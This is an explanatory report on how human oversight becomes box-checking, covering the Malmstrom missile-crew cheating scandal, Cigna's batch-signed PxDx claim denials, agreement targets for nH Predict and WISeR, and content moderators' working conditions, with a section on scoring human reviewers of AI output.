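Drone pilots remained eligible for a bonus in 2026 and could apply between April 1 and May 31, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force announces FY26 aviation bonus* (2026). The maximum across all kinds of flying was $50,000 a year, but the announcement doesn't give the rate for drone pilots. The improved terms for shorter contracts went mainly to fighter, bomber and U-2 pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Offering Bonuses up to $600K for Aviators to Stay* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how much such bonuses alone help retain experienced pilots.

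A smaller payment may be meant to address the old weakness in training. The Department of the Air Force's budget document *Military Personnel, Air Force* (2026) includes an extra $500 a month for officers in two attack squadrons, one at Hancock Field in New York and one at March Air Reserve Base in California. Both bases train Reaper crews. The payment covers fewer than 50 officers, and the document doesn't identify them as instructors.

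Meanwhile, the Air Force's Reaper fleet shrank from 182 aircraft in October 2025 to about 135 in May 2026, after the start of the war with Iran. The service's long-standing minimum is 189. Air Force Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (2026) counted 24 Reapers lost in the campaign, and The Washington Times (2026) later reported 28, citing the Congressional Research Service.

The aircraft losses have barely reduced the need for crews. The Air Force was still flying 56 combat lines in May, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026), only four fewer than in 2015. When a missile destroys a Reaper, the crew flying it from Nevada is unharmed and can work the next shift.

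Replacing the aircraft will take time because the production line closed in 2024 and would need two to three years to restart (Stassis 2026, *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a measure to limit Reaper retirements and increase the fleet by 2028 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*). The manufacturer has offered a larger, more expensive model, and the Air Force could bring some older Reapers out of storage.

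*US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that officials said in September they were speeding up work on a cheaper successor to the Reaper that the Air Force could better afford to lose. How many pilots and sensor operators the new aircraft needs will depend largely on how much of the flying and searching its software can do. This uncertainty makes it harder for a young 18X pilot to judge whether a long commitment is worthwhile, and for the Air Force to know how many such commitments to pay for.

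## Nuclear missile crews and the cheating scandal of 2014

Like drone crews, Air Force missile officers watch a system around the clock. They sit underground in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, ready to launch intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that nobody has ever fired in war. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly tests. By late March investigators had implicated 91 of Malmstrom's launch officers. The base had roughly 190, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014).

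The tests were meant to check that each officer knew the job. Officers who copied the answers met the requirement without showing that they knew it, so the scandal is an example of box-checking in a job where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Twenty-four hours underground

*Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014) describes the job as it was in early 2013. Two officers spent each 24-hour shift, called an alert, in a launch control center, a sealed capsule beneath a building that looks like a farmhouse. They monitored ten missiles in silos miles away, ran routine checks and responded to exercises and alarms. One could sleep when nothing required both. An officer normally did eight alerts a month. With briefings and the long drive, each took about 32 hours, for a total of about 256 hours a month before any training.

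Each month, crews also had three classroom sessions, a simulator session and three tests of about 30 questions each, with a pass mark of 90%. Units could spend months preparing for inspections of their bases. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had called the inspections excessive and warned that crews took them as a sign of distrust.

Most crew members were between 22 and 27. They typically spent four years at a missile base, then moved to space operations or a staff job, and the few who returned to lead a squadron did so 10 to 14 years later. Squadrons therefore had plenty of lieutenants and captains, one or two lieutenant colonels and very few majors to act as mentors. This account comes from *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), an Air Force officer's thesis that summarizes the service's investigation report in detail.

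### The Malmstrom investigation

The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident. Its criminal investigators were looking into drug use by two officers at a base in California, and text messages on their phones led to officers elsewhere, including two at Malmstrom. Lowther (2015) recounts in *A year later* that the investigators then found test material on officers' phones. In its first announcement, which Edwards Air Force Base republished, the Air Force said that an officer had shared answers with 16 others, that 17 more admitted they had at least known about the sharing, and that none of them had reported it.

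The number of suspects grew to 100, of whom investigators cleared nine. Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, who came from the Air Force's training command, reviewed 88 of the cases and confirmed wrongdoing in 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists what those 79 officers did:

| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received answers | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
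| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

Four officers, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", were at the center of the exchange, according to PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014). They passed on material in text messages and photographs, one of which showed a classified answer. Phone records suggested that the cheating had lasted from November 2011 to November 2013. Some officers had taken part once and others many times.

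On March 27, 2014, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran the command responsible for the missiles, announced the consequences in the US Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The Air Force removed nine of Malmstrom's leaders, including four squadron commanders and the officer who oversaw standards and evaluation. The base's wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. None of them had taken part in the cheating, but Wilson said they should have known what their crews were doing. The officers who cheated faced penalties ranging from a letter of counseling to a court-martial.

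It is unclear how far the cheating spread. The Air Force found no evidence of it at the other two missile bases, but it searched less thoroughly there. Wilson said investigators had asked every crew member about compromised tests, and would have gone further if a phone at Malmstrom had shown a link to another base. Focus groups at all three bases showed similar attitudes to testing.

Wilson also thought the incident would probably never have happened without the ring's central members. That may be true of sharing answers by text message, but there are signs that cheating was an older habit. In the investigators' survey of missile officers, 60.2% agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behavior, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. The survey followed the first news reports, which may have affected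 the answers. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, argued that officers so junior had probably adopted existing standards. The investigation also found that instructors at the missile school had led some trainees to expect help on tests.

### Why capable officers cheated

Wilson said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores, and that none had needed the answers to pass. He had an interest in reassuring the public, and the cheating had made the old scores too unreliable to check his claim against. But his explanation is plausible because the official standard was much lower than the unofficial one.

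The official standard was a score of 90%. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that commanders had sometimes decided promotions on scores alone, and officers believed that anything below 100% counted against them. Some received formal letters of counseling or admonishment for missing a target score, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Force Improvements*.

The unofficial standard of perfect scores was much harder to meet than the official one. Suppose an officer has a 98% chance of answering any question correctly and takes three 30-question tests a month. She will pass all three about 99% of the time, but her chance of answering all 90 questions correctly is only 0.98⁹⁰, or about 16%. Even an officer with a 99.5% chance on each question would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of getting perfect scores for a whole year. Commanders who expected perfection were asking for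 results that competent officers could rarely achieve honestly.

Commanders relied on the scores partly because they had little else to judge officers by. When an alert goes well, nothing happens, so, as Fujii-Takamoto points out, a supervisor could tell officers apart only by their mistakes. Commanders also wanted high averages to show their superiors that a unit was ready for inspection. Because perfect scores were useful to people at several levels of the hierarchy, those people had little reason to ask how crews achieved them.

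The monthly training was supposed to refresh the skills of officers who had already qualified for the year. Crews came to see it as an exam that could damage their careers, and concluded that they shouldn't admit weaknesses. Deputies became reluctant to ask questions. Officers who hide what they don't know can't get help with it, so the tests were probably making crews less competent as well as failing to measure their competence.

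Giving a colleague the answers could also feel like loyalty. Officers worked in pairs on alert but took the tests alone, and crew commanders felt responsible for their deputies. Senior leaders took each test together beforehand to check that it was fair, but this looked to the crews like leaders helping one another. The investigators concluded that leaders had blurred the line between acceptable help and cheating. Drone crews who misreported their rest had a similar motive.

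The career system created a further incentive. Officers who did well on crew became instructors and then moved into office jobs, so a perfect record was partly a way to spend less time underground.

### RAND's warning

The RAND study began more than a year before the scandal. In November 2012 the commander of Twentieth Air Force, which runs the three missile bases, asked for help with stress and dissatisfaction among his personnel. The researchers had 90 days. They held 30 focus groups with 127 volunteers, including 15 spouses, and also gave them questionnaires. Only 13 of the participants were missile operators, the officers who work in the capsules.

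Participants rated the stress of their jobs from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "moderately stressful". A separate ten-item scale measured burnout, and a group average of 4 or more indicated that the group was burned out. Here are the averages for four of the groups, with agreement on two other statements rated from 1 to 5:

| | Missile operators | Junior guards | Security lieutenants | Chefs at missile sites |
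|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (1–7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Burnout (1–7) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| "I enjoy my job" (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| "I am often really bored" (1–5) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The missile operators reported more stress than any other group. Stress alone doesn't explain the burnout scores, because security lieutenants found their jobs as stressful as junior guards did but were much less burned out. The three groups that crossed the burnout threshold also enjoyed their jobs least. The researchers suggest that enjoying a stressful job may protect people from burnout, but burnout could equally make people stop enjoying their work. Boredom matched burnout less closely than lack of enjoyment did, since the chefs were burned out but not often bored.

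About a third of participants in the later drone study by Hardison and colleagues showed signs of burnout, whereas the average missile operator scored above the threshold. The comparison is rough because it includes only 13 missile operators.

Twelve of the 13 operators complained in writing about leadership or organizational culture, a larger share than in any other group. Across the occupations, people described micromanagement, a fear of mistakes and a preoccupation with avoiding blame. One participant said that people no longer cared whether things went properly and only wanted to stay out of trouble.

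RAND briefed Air Force leaders in February 2013, while the cheating was going on. After the Associated Press obtained the study that November, a spokesman for the missile command said it was useful but should be read alongside larger surveys, one of which had more than 3,500 participants (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout*). He was right that the sample was too small for reliable averages. But a small study can identify a problem worth checking, and commanders evidently hadn't learned of the cheating from the larger surveys.

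### The Force Improvement Program

In February 2014 the missile command set up the Force Improvement Program to find out what was wrong beyond the cheating. Its 69-person team came mostly from the missile bases but included Navy submariners and bomber crews. The team collected nearly 2,000 surveys and interviewed 835 people. By the end of May the command had agreed to adopt 98% of more than 300 recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

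The most direct remedy was to record the monthly tests as pass or fail. The pass mark stayed at 90%, but an officer's performance report no longer gave an average score such as 98.9%. The command also copied the way the Air Force evaluates aircrews. Every 17 months, missile officers would take an open-book and a closed-book test, respond to emergencies in a simulator, and then do an alert with an evaluator watching. This gave supervisors something to judge besides a written score.

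Wilson also wanted to return some decisions to the crews, because some had been calling their squadron commander for permission to make decisions that a lieutenant should have been able to make. Twentieth Air Force's *Force Improvement Program benefits AFGSC, Malmstrom* explains that officers would now serve first as crew members, then spend a three-year tour as an instructor, evaluator or flight commander. That should give squadrons more of the experienced people they had lacked.

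The Air Force also created a medal for nuclear service. In September 2014 it announced extra pay for selected nuclear jobs (Air Force Global Strike Command's *Force Improvement Program continues to move forward* (2014)). Air Force personnel staff had already recommended special pay and a medal for missile duty after a survey in 2009, but the service hadn't acted on either.

A group of senior retired officers later reviewed the results. Major General Michael Fortney, the missile command's vice commander, said they had found "tremendous improvement in morale" and that some work remained, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This is weak evidence, because he was describing his own command's program and declined to name the reviewers or give their number. The recurring survey of the missile force that RAND had recommended would be better evidence. Higher morale also wouldn't by itself show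 that fewer officers were leaving or that the cheating had stopped.

### Low prestige or the testing regime?

Missile duty had low prestige. After the Cold War, the Air Force disbanded the command that had run the missiles and moved the missiles to two other commands in quick succession. It also cut the headquarters posts that dealt with missiles. When the Malmstrom investigators met 15 trainees at the missile school, none wanted to be a missile officer.

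But the testing regime explains the form the cheating took much better than low prestige does, because perfect scores earned rewards that merely passing didn't. An officer who thought the job was worthless might have been content with 91%, but the officers at Malmstrom risked their careers for the last few points, which suggests that they still cared about promotion.

Low prestige probably helped produce the testing regime. In 2007, after the Air Force had neglected its nuclear forces for years, a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country. A Pentagon task force then recommended more frequent inspections, more staff and more attention from leaders. The neglect had also left squadrons short of mid-ranking officers who could judge crews by working alongside them, so commanders relied more on test scores.

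However, the Air Force confirmed cheating only at Malmstrom, even though all three bases had the same low standing and similar testing. If no one cheated at the other two, then perfect-score testing created the temptation, but cheating on this scale also required something else, such as a few officers willing to distribute the answers. The testing regime explains more if cheating at the other bases went undetected.

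The Air Force changed testing, pay, recognition and careers at about the same time, so the effects of its reforms can't show whether the demand for perfect scores or low prestige caused the cheating. It could have learned more by introducing pass/fail tests at one base a year before the other reforms, then giving all three bases the same unannounced test. On the available evidence, the demand for perfect scores was the immediate cause and low prestige was a background factor.

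### Scoring AI overseers

Scoring people who review an AI system's outputs on how often they agree with a senior reviewer can reward them for not looking. Suppose 1% of the outputs are faulty and the senior reviewer is always right. Someone who approves everything will agree with her 99% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the faults but wrongly rejects 2% of the good outputs will agree only 97.8% of the time (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.98). If promotion depends on agreement, the reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be promoted ahead of the careful one. Employers should count missed faults and false alarms separately.

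Planted errors avoid that problem, but Malmstrom shows how a useful test can go wrong once careers depend on it. Reviewers who need a perfect score have a strong incentive to tell one another which cases are plants. An employer can reduce the temptation by setting a realistic pass mark and ignoring differences above it. Giving each reviewer different planted errors would make shared answers much less useful. Keeping practice separate from assessment also helps, because reviewers can then make mistakes and ask about them without creating a permanent record.

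Test conditions should match those of the job. If reviewers normally consult a colleague about difficult cases, they should be able to do so during tests, perhaps with a score for the pair. Malmstrom's officers had to work as a team underground, but the same cooperation counted as misconduct when they were tested in the classroom.

Missile officers had no speed targets, so the scandal is weaker evidence about scoring people on how many cases they complete. A similar risk is likely, though, because a reviewer can complete more cases by approving them without reading them, just as an officer could raise a test score without learning the material.

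Managers need protection from the same incentives. If a manager's bonus depends on her team's average score, she has little reason to investigate when that average looks too good. Someone outside her team should choose the planted errors and see the results first. If the team's detection rate suddenly approaches 100%, that person should test the team on a new set of errors, without warning, before anyone gets a bonus.

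## Insurance doctors who approved denials in bulk

In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without opening the patients' files. One of these doctors had worked there for over 30 years. The officers who cheated at Malmstrom were mostly lieutenants in a job few people wanted, but the Cigna case suggests that box-checking also happens among experienced members of a respected profession.

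### How PxDx worked

An insurer can refuse to pay for a test or treatment that it considers medically unnecessary, but in many states a company doctor, known as a medical director, must review the claim first. A nurse usually screened the claim before the medical director saw it. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay for a blood test.

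Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, to find savings. His team listed the diagnoses that justified particular tests and procedures, and Cigna built a system around the list called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It worked like this:

1. A doctor treats a patient and sends Cigna a bill, with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure.
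3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the software passes the claim to a medical director as a proposed denial.
5. The medical director signs it electronically, usually in a batch with many others, and the patient receives a letter with the director's name on it.
6. The patient can appeal, or the treating doctor can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code.

One former Cigna doctor said the fifth step took about ten seconds for 50 claims. Former employees said medical directors saw no patient records at this stage. Two of the doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

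Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these letters after a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and ruled that the test was justified.

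Cigna says that more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and that the result doesn't change treatment for patients without one of them. That may be a sensible general policy, but nobody could tell whether van Terheyden was an exception without reading his file.

### How much attention each claim could get

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica reviewed. That comes to about 100 hours in total. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit summarize their cases, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another.

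The number of claims each doctor handled puts a limit on the time available, whatever the true average was:

seconds per claim = (reviewing hours × 3,600) / number of claims

ProPublica published two-month totals for three medical directors. The table assumes each worked 160 hours a month and only reviewed PxDx claims. Its last column gives the number of full-time doctors needed to spend five minutes on each claim.

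| | Denials in two months | Most time possible per claim | Doctors needed at five minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director who signed van Terheyden's letter | 121,000 | 9.5 seconds | 32 |
| Second director | over 80,000 | 14 seconds | 21 |
| Third director | over 63,000 | 18 seconds | 16 |
| All Cigna directors | over 300,000 | unknown | 78 |

If each doctor could spend only 120 hours a month on reviews, Cigna would need 104 doctors instead of 78. The totals come from an internal spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the totals represent denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

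Cigna could have afforded short reviews for at least some services. When it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing each case for five minutes would have taken 1,483 hours a year, less than a full-time job for one doctor. Cigna added the test without such reviews.

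A doctor can't do much in five minutes, though, if the patient's records aren't attached. Obtaining and reading them would have cost more than $135, if the former executives' estimate is right. So when a test is cheap, an insurer has reason either to pay for it without review or to deny the claim automatically and tell the patient that no doctor looked at it. Cigna had promised its members that a doctor would decide, according to the lawsuit that followed.

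### Cigna's defense and the court case

In a reply on its website, Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost services and automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through it. The review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. Cigna also said its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. ProPublica reported that the directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, but it did not report that their pay depended on the scores.

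The 94% figure describes claims that no medical director had to look at. A better test of the reviews would be how often directors refused to sign one of the remaining denials, but neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's article gives that number.

Cigna says its medical directors had enough information to decide. According to its part of the scheduling report, they could look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic details on the claim. It also says the software only matches codes, and in its formal answer to the lawsuit Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". If the software only matches codes, it was much simpler than most AI systems, but the doctors were still in a similar position to anyone who approves a machine's recommendations. It's also unclear what a doctor was supposed to add if a claim involved nothing more than matching two codes.

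Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The most important decision so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors used the system to issue the denials. Judge Dale Drozd answered that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

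At that stage, a judge must generally assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Drozd therefore found only that the patients would have a valid case if Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, not that the doctors had done so. He dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx, since they had offered no evidence against it. The other three could go on arguing that Cigna had failed in its legal duty to follow the plans' terms.

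Another plaintiff left the case on August 12, 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to ask to represent everyone with similar denials, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had already scheduled a trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The documents and testimony may eventually show how long the doctors spent on the denials and how often they disagreed with the software, but no trial has yet tested either side's account.

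### nH Predict and pressure to agree

The main complaint in a dispute over another insurer is that reviewers weren't free to disagree with the software. NaviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. NaviHealth staff then followed the patient's progress and helped manage the stay.

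Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT in 2023 that managers had set these employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, an employee could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home early.

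UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. Families of patients sued the company in Minnesota in 2023, alleging among other things that employees who departed from the predictions risked losing their jobs. In February 2025 a federal judge let their breach-of-contract claims proceed but dismissed most of the others. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

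The families also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, because patients who appealed won about that often. But they say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those patients probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often the program is wrong. According to the insurance broker NFP, a US Senate committee looked at the industry more broadly and found that claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. A higher denial rate doesn't by itself show how many denials were mistaken.

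Giving staff a target for how often they agree with the software undermines oversight even if they have plenty of time. A nurse who sees that a patient can't yet climb the stairs at home knows enough to correct the software's prediction, but the target gives her a reason not to. An employer can still study how often reviewers disagree with an AI system, as long as it doesn't reward them for agreeing.

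### California's rules

When Cigna's patients sued, California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the medical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' approval of the denials satisfied this law. Drozd, again assuming that the allegations were true, disagreed and wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

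A newer and more specific California law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. It bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

SB 1120 specifies what the reviewer must consider, which makes box-checking easier to detect. An inspector could compare the time of each denial with a log showing whether the reviewer had opened the patient's record. But the law doesn't set a minimum review time or stop an insurer from ranking its doctors by speed, so it protects their time only indirectly and does little to protect their independence. State rules also have limited reach because federal law exempts many employers' health plans from state insurance regulation.

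### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The federal government began its own experiment with automated review in January 2026, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It covers patients in six states who have traditional Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. It applies to more than a dozen procedures, including knee arthroscopy for arthritis and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can request approval in advance or have Medicare check the bill before paying it.

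Technology companies carry out the reviews and may use AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. But a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Requests must include clinical information, such as test results and notes from recent visits, so the clinician should have much more information than a doctor approving PxDx denials did.

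CMS generally gives companies three days to answer a request. None of the safeguards it lists against wrongful denials guarantees the clinician a minimum amount of time on each case. A company with 10,000 proposed denials a month and five clinicians, each with 120 hours to review them, could give each case 3.6 minutes. If its software proposed twice as many, the time would fall to 1.8 minutes, and the company would still comply with the requirement for human review.

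Clinicians' independence is a bigger concern, because the companies that employ them receive a share of the money Medicare saves. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) cites GAO's finding that the companies' pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim. A clinician who overrules the software and approves a treatment therefore reduces her employer's income. The law firm Jones Day (2025) notes that several states ban similar arrangements for commercial health plans.

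CMS has tried to offset this incentive. It audits decisions, cuts payments to inaccurate companies and can remove them from the program. Companies must review resubmitted requests at their own expense, and they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a bill, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). If a patient gives up on the treatment after a refusal, nobody can appeal, so only the audits can catch a mistake.

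The early results are worrying, though we can learn little from them about the clinicians. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, based on about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that use of the affected services also fell significantly. The fall could mean that WISeR prevented wasteful procedures, kept patients from care they needed, or both.

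CMS could check whether the clinicians exercise any judgment by publishing how many cases each one reviews per hour and how often they overrule the software. It could also have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

### Did the doctors' standing matter?

The Cigna case is good evidence that high professional standing doesn't prevent doctors from approving denials without reviewing them. The medical directors had the training to judge whether a test was necessary, but they couldn't apply it to records they didn't see. Automation bias doesn't fully explain what happened, because the doctors had little to check the software's answer against.

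Workload fits best of the three explanations, although Cigna hadn't simply run short of doctors. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. The system saved money partly by avoiding that work. Recruiting doctors with more distinguished records would have changed nothing unless Cigna had also given them the files and the time to read them.

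Lack of feedback probably contributed. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and a different doctor handled van Terheyden's appeal, so a medical director could make the same mistake many times without hearing about it. It is less clear whether the directors lacked authority. They could presumably refuse to sign a denial, but there is no public evidence of what happened to anyone who did. If the reports about NaviHealth are accurate, lack of authority was the main problem there.

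Low prestige could still have played a part, because doctors who respect their profession may not respect this job. Van Terheyden resented being second-guessed by "someone with no knowledge of me", and two former medical directors considered the system unfair to patients. These few critics may not represent the profession, and we would need a survey of physicians to know how it regards insurance reviewers. If the job has a poor reputation, good doctors may avoid it.

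The outside reviewer who overturned van Terheyden's denial was also a doctor, but read the record and didn't work for Cigna. One case isn't enough to show that those conditions made the difference. An insurer could test this by planting claims in which the codes didn't match but the patient's record clearly justified payment. Some of its medical directors would get complete files and five minutes per claim, while the others continued as before.

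## Content moderators and AI raters: oversight as contract work

Cigna's medical directors were experienced professionals on the insurer's own staff. Many of the people who check online content and AI output work for a contractor instead, often on terms of a year or less. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, usually after users or software flag them. Raters label data or grade an AI model's answers.

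### From platform to vendor to worker

A platform such as Facebook writes its own rules on what people may post, then pays an outsourcing firm to apply them. The firm hires the moderators, assigns their shifts and measures their work, but the platform decides what the firm must deliver and how long the contract lasts. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). At that speed, a moderator would make between 960 and 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

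*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) draws on workers' contracts obtained through European data protection law, which lets people demand copies of the personal data a company holds about them. Five workers in Kenya and Nigeria requested their records from Sama and Teleperformance, two vendors that have worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. Four received a contract or an appointment letter. Five people are too few to represent the industry. Several of the paper's authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, but the documents came from the companies themselves.

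One Teleperformance moderator was hired on a customer service contract and told the job would only involve translation. Another had a three-month contract. At Sama, one worker's contract renewals shrank from a year to a week, followed by a three-month extension. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify, and workers said they never saw their evaluation scores. A Sama job description required close knowledge of local politics and society but didn't mention disturbing material or use the words "content moderation".

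Sama's secrecy agreement covered any information about the company's operations and lasted for five years after a worker left. Tighanimine and colleagues point out that it could stop moderators from discussing their hours, tasks and performance standards, even to organize a union. Some secrecy is reasonable because moderators see users' private material, but protecting that material doesn't require a vendor to hide accuracy targets from the moderators who have to meet them.

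A moderator can be promoted to quality analyst, checking other people's decisions, but still works for the vendor and has no say in the platform's rules. *Content Moderation Futures*, a 2025 study, describes the distance between platforms' own employees and their contract moderators. One participant wanted companies to value moderators "like you do an engineer" in pay and benefits. Moderation is still better than the previous job for some people. Of the 160 moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 89 had moved from customer support, and half of those said the change had improved their wellbeing.

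### Health and turnover

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Participants spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On questionnaires, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. The paper also says that about half the sample probably had PTSD, but that figure covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

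The researchers then compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labelers and technical support workers, whose jobs didn't involve distressing content. The two groups had similar pay, hours and education. Everyone filled out the questionnaires, and trained interviewers also assessed them.

| | Moderators | Labelers and support staff |
|---|---|---|
| Above PTSD cut-off on questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
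| PTSD diagnosis at interview | 5% | 0% |
| Above depression cut-off on questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking | 11% | 38% |

The questionnaire flagged five of the 19 moderators for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed only one. If questionnaires overstate PTSD as much elsewhere, the true rate in the international sample is well below 26%. In the interviews, moderators were still 8.2 times as likely as the others to have a current mood disorder, which works out at six of the 19 compared with one of the 26. Groups this small can't give precise rates, but they suggest that depression is more common than PTSD among moderators.

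Labelers are a better comparison than moderators for most AI raters, who don't spend their days looking at violence. Nearly a third of the labelers scored above the depression cut-off, but without a sample from other occupations it's impossible to say whether the work was the cause. Red-teamers, who test AI models by provoking them into producing harmful material, are closer to moderators, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains.

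Gauthier and colleagues argue that management matters as well as exposure. In the international sample, worse workplace culture predicted slightly more depression, while daily hours of exposure to distressing content were not a statistically significant predictor of depression or PTSD symptoms. However, the same analysis controlled for how often people had intrusive memories of the work and how much these upset them. Exposure probably does harm partly through such memories, so controlling for them could hide much of the effect of the hours.

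Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day reported more distress than those who saw it weekly, monthly or less. Their survey reached about 80% of the moderators at one company in the entertainment industry, so the unhappiest people were less likely to dominate the results. Of those surveyed, 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 35% in an earlier online survey with no defined pool of respondents. The lower figure is probably more reliable for that company, but the two workforces differed in age and location, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

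Counseling had mixed results. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services reported fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from contact with other people's suffering, but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. A moderator whose contract is about to expire may well hesitate to tell the vendor's counselor that she is struggling.

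The vendor TaskUs gives its moderators paid time during shifts to learn coping skills. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), who work for TaskUs, tracked 311 of these moderators in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. Secondary trauma scores barely changed over about a year, from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, and burnout rose slightly from a low level. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the training kept the scores down.

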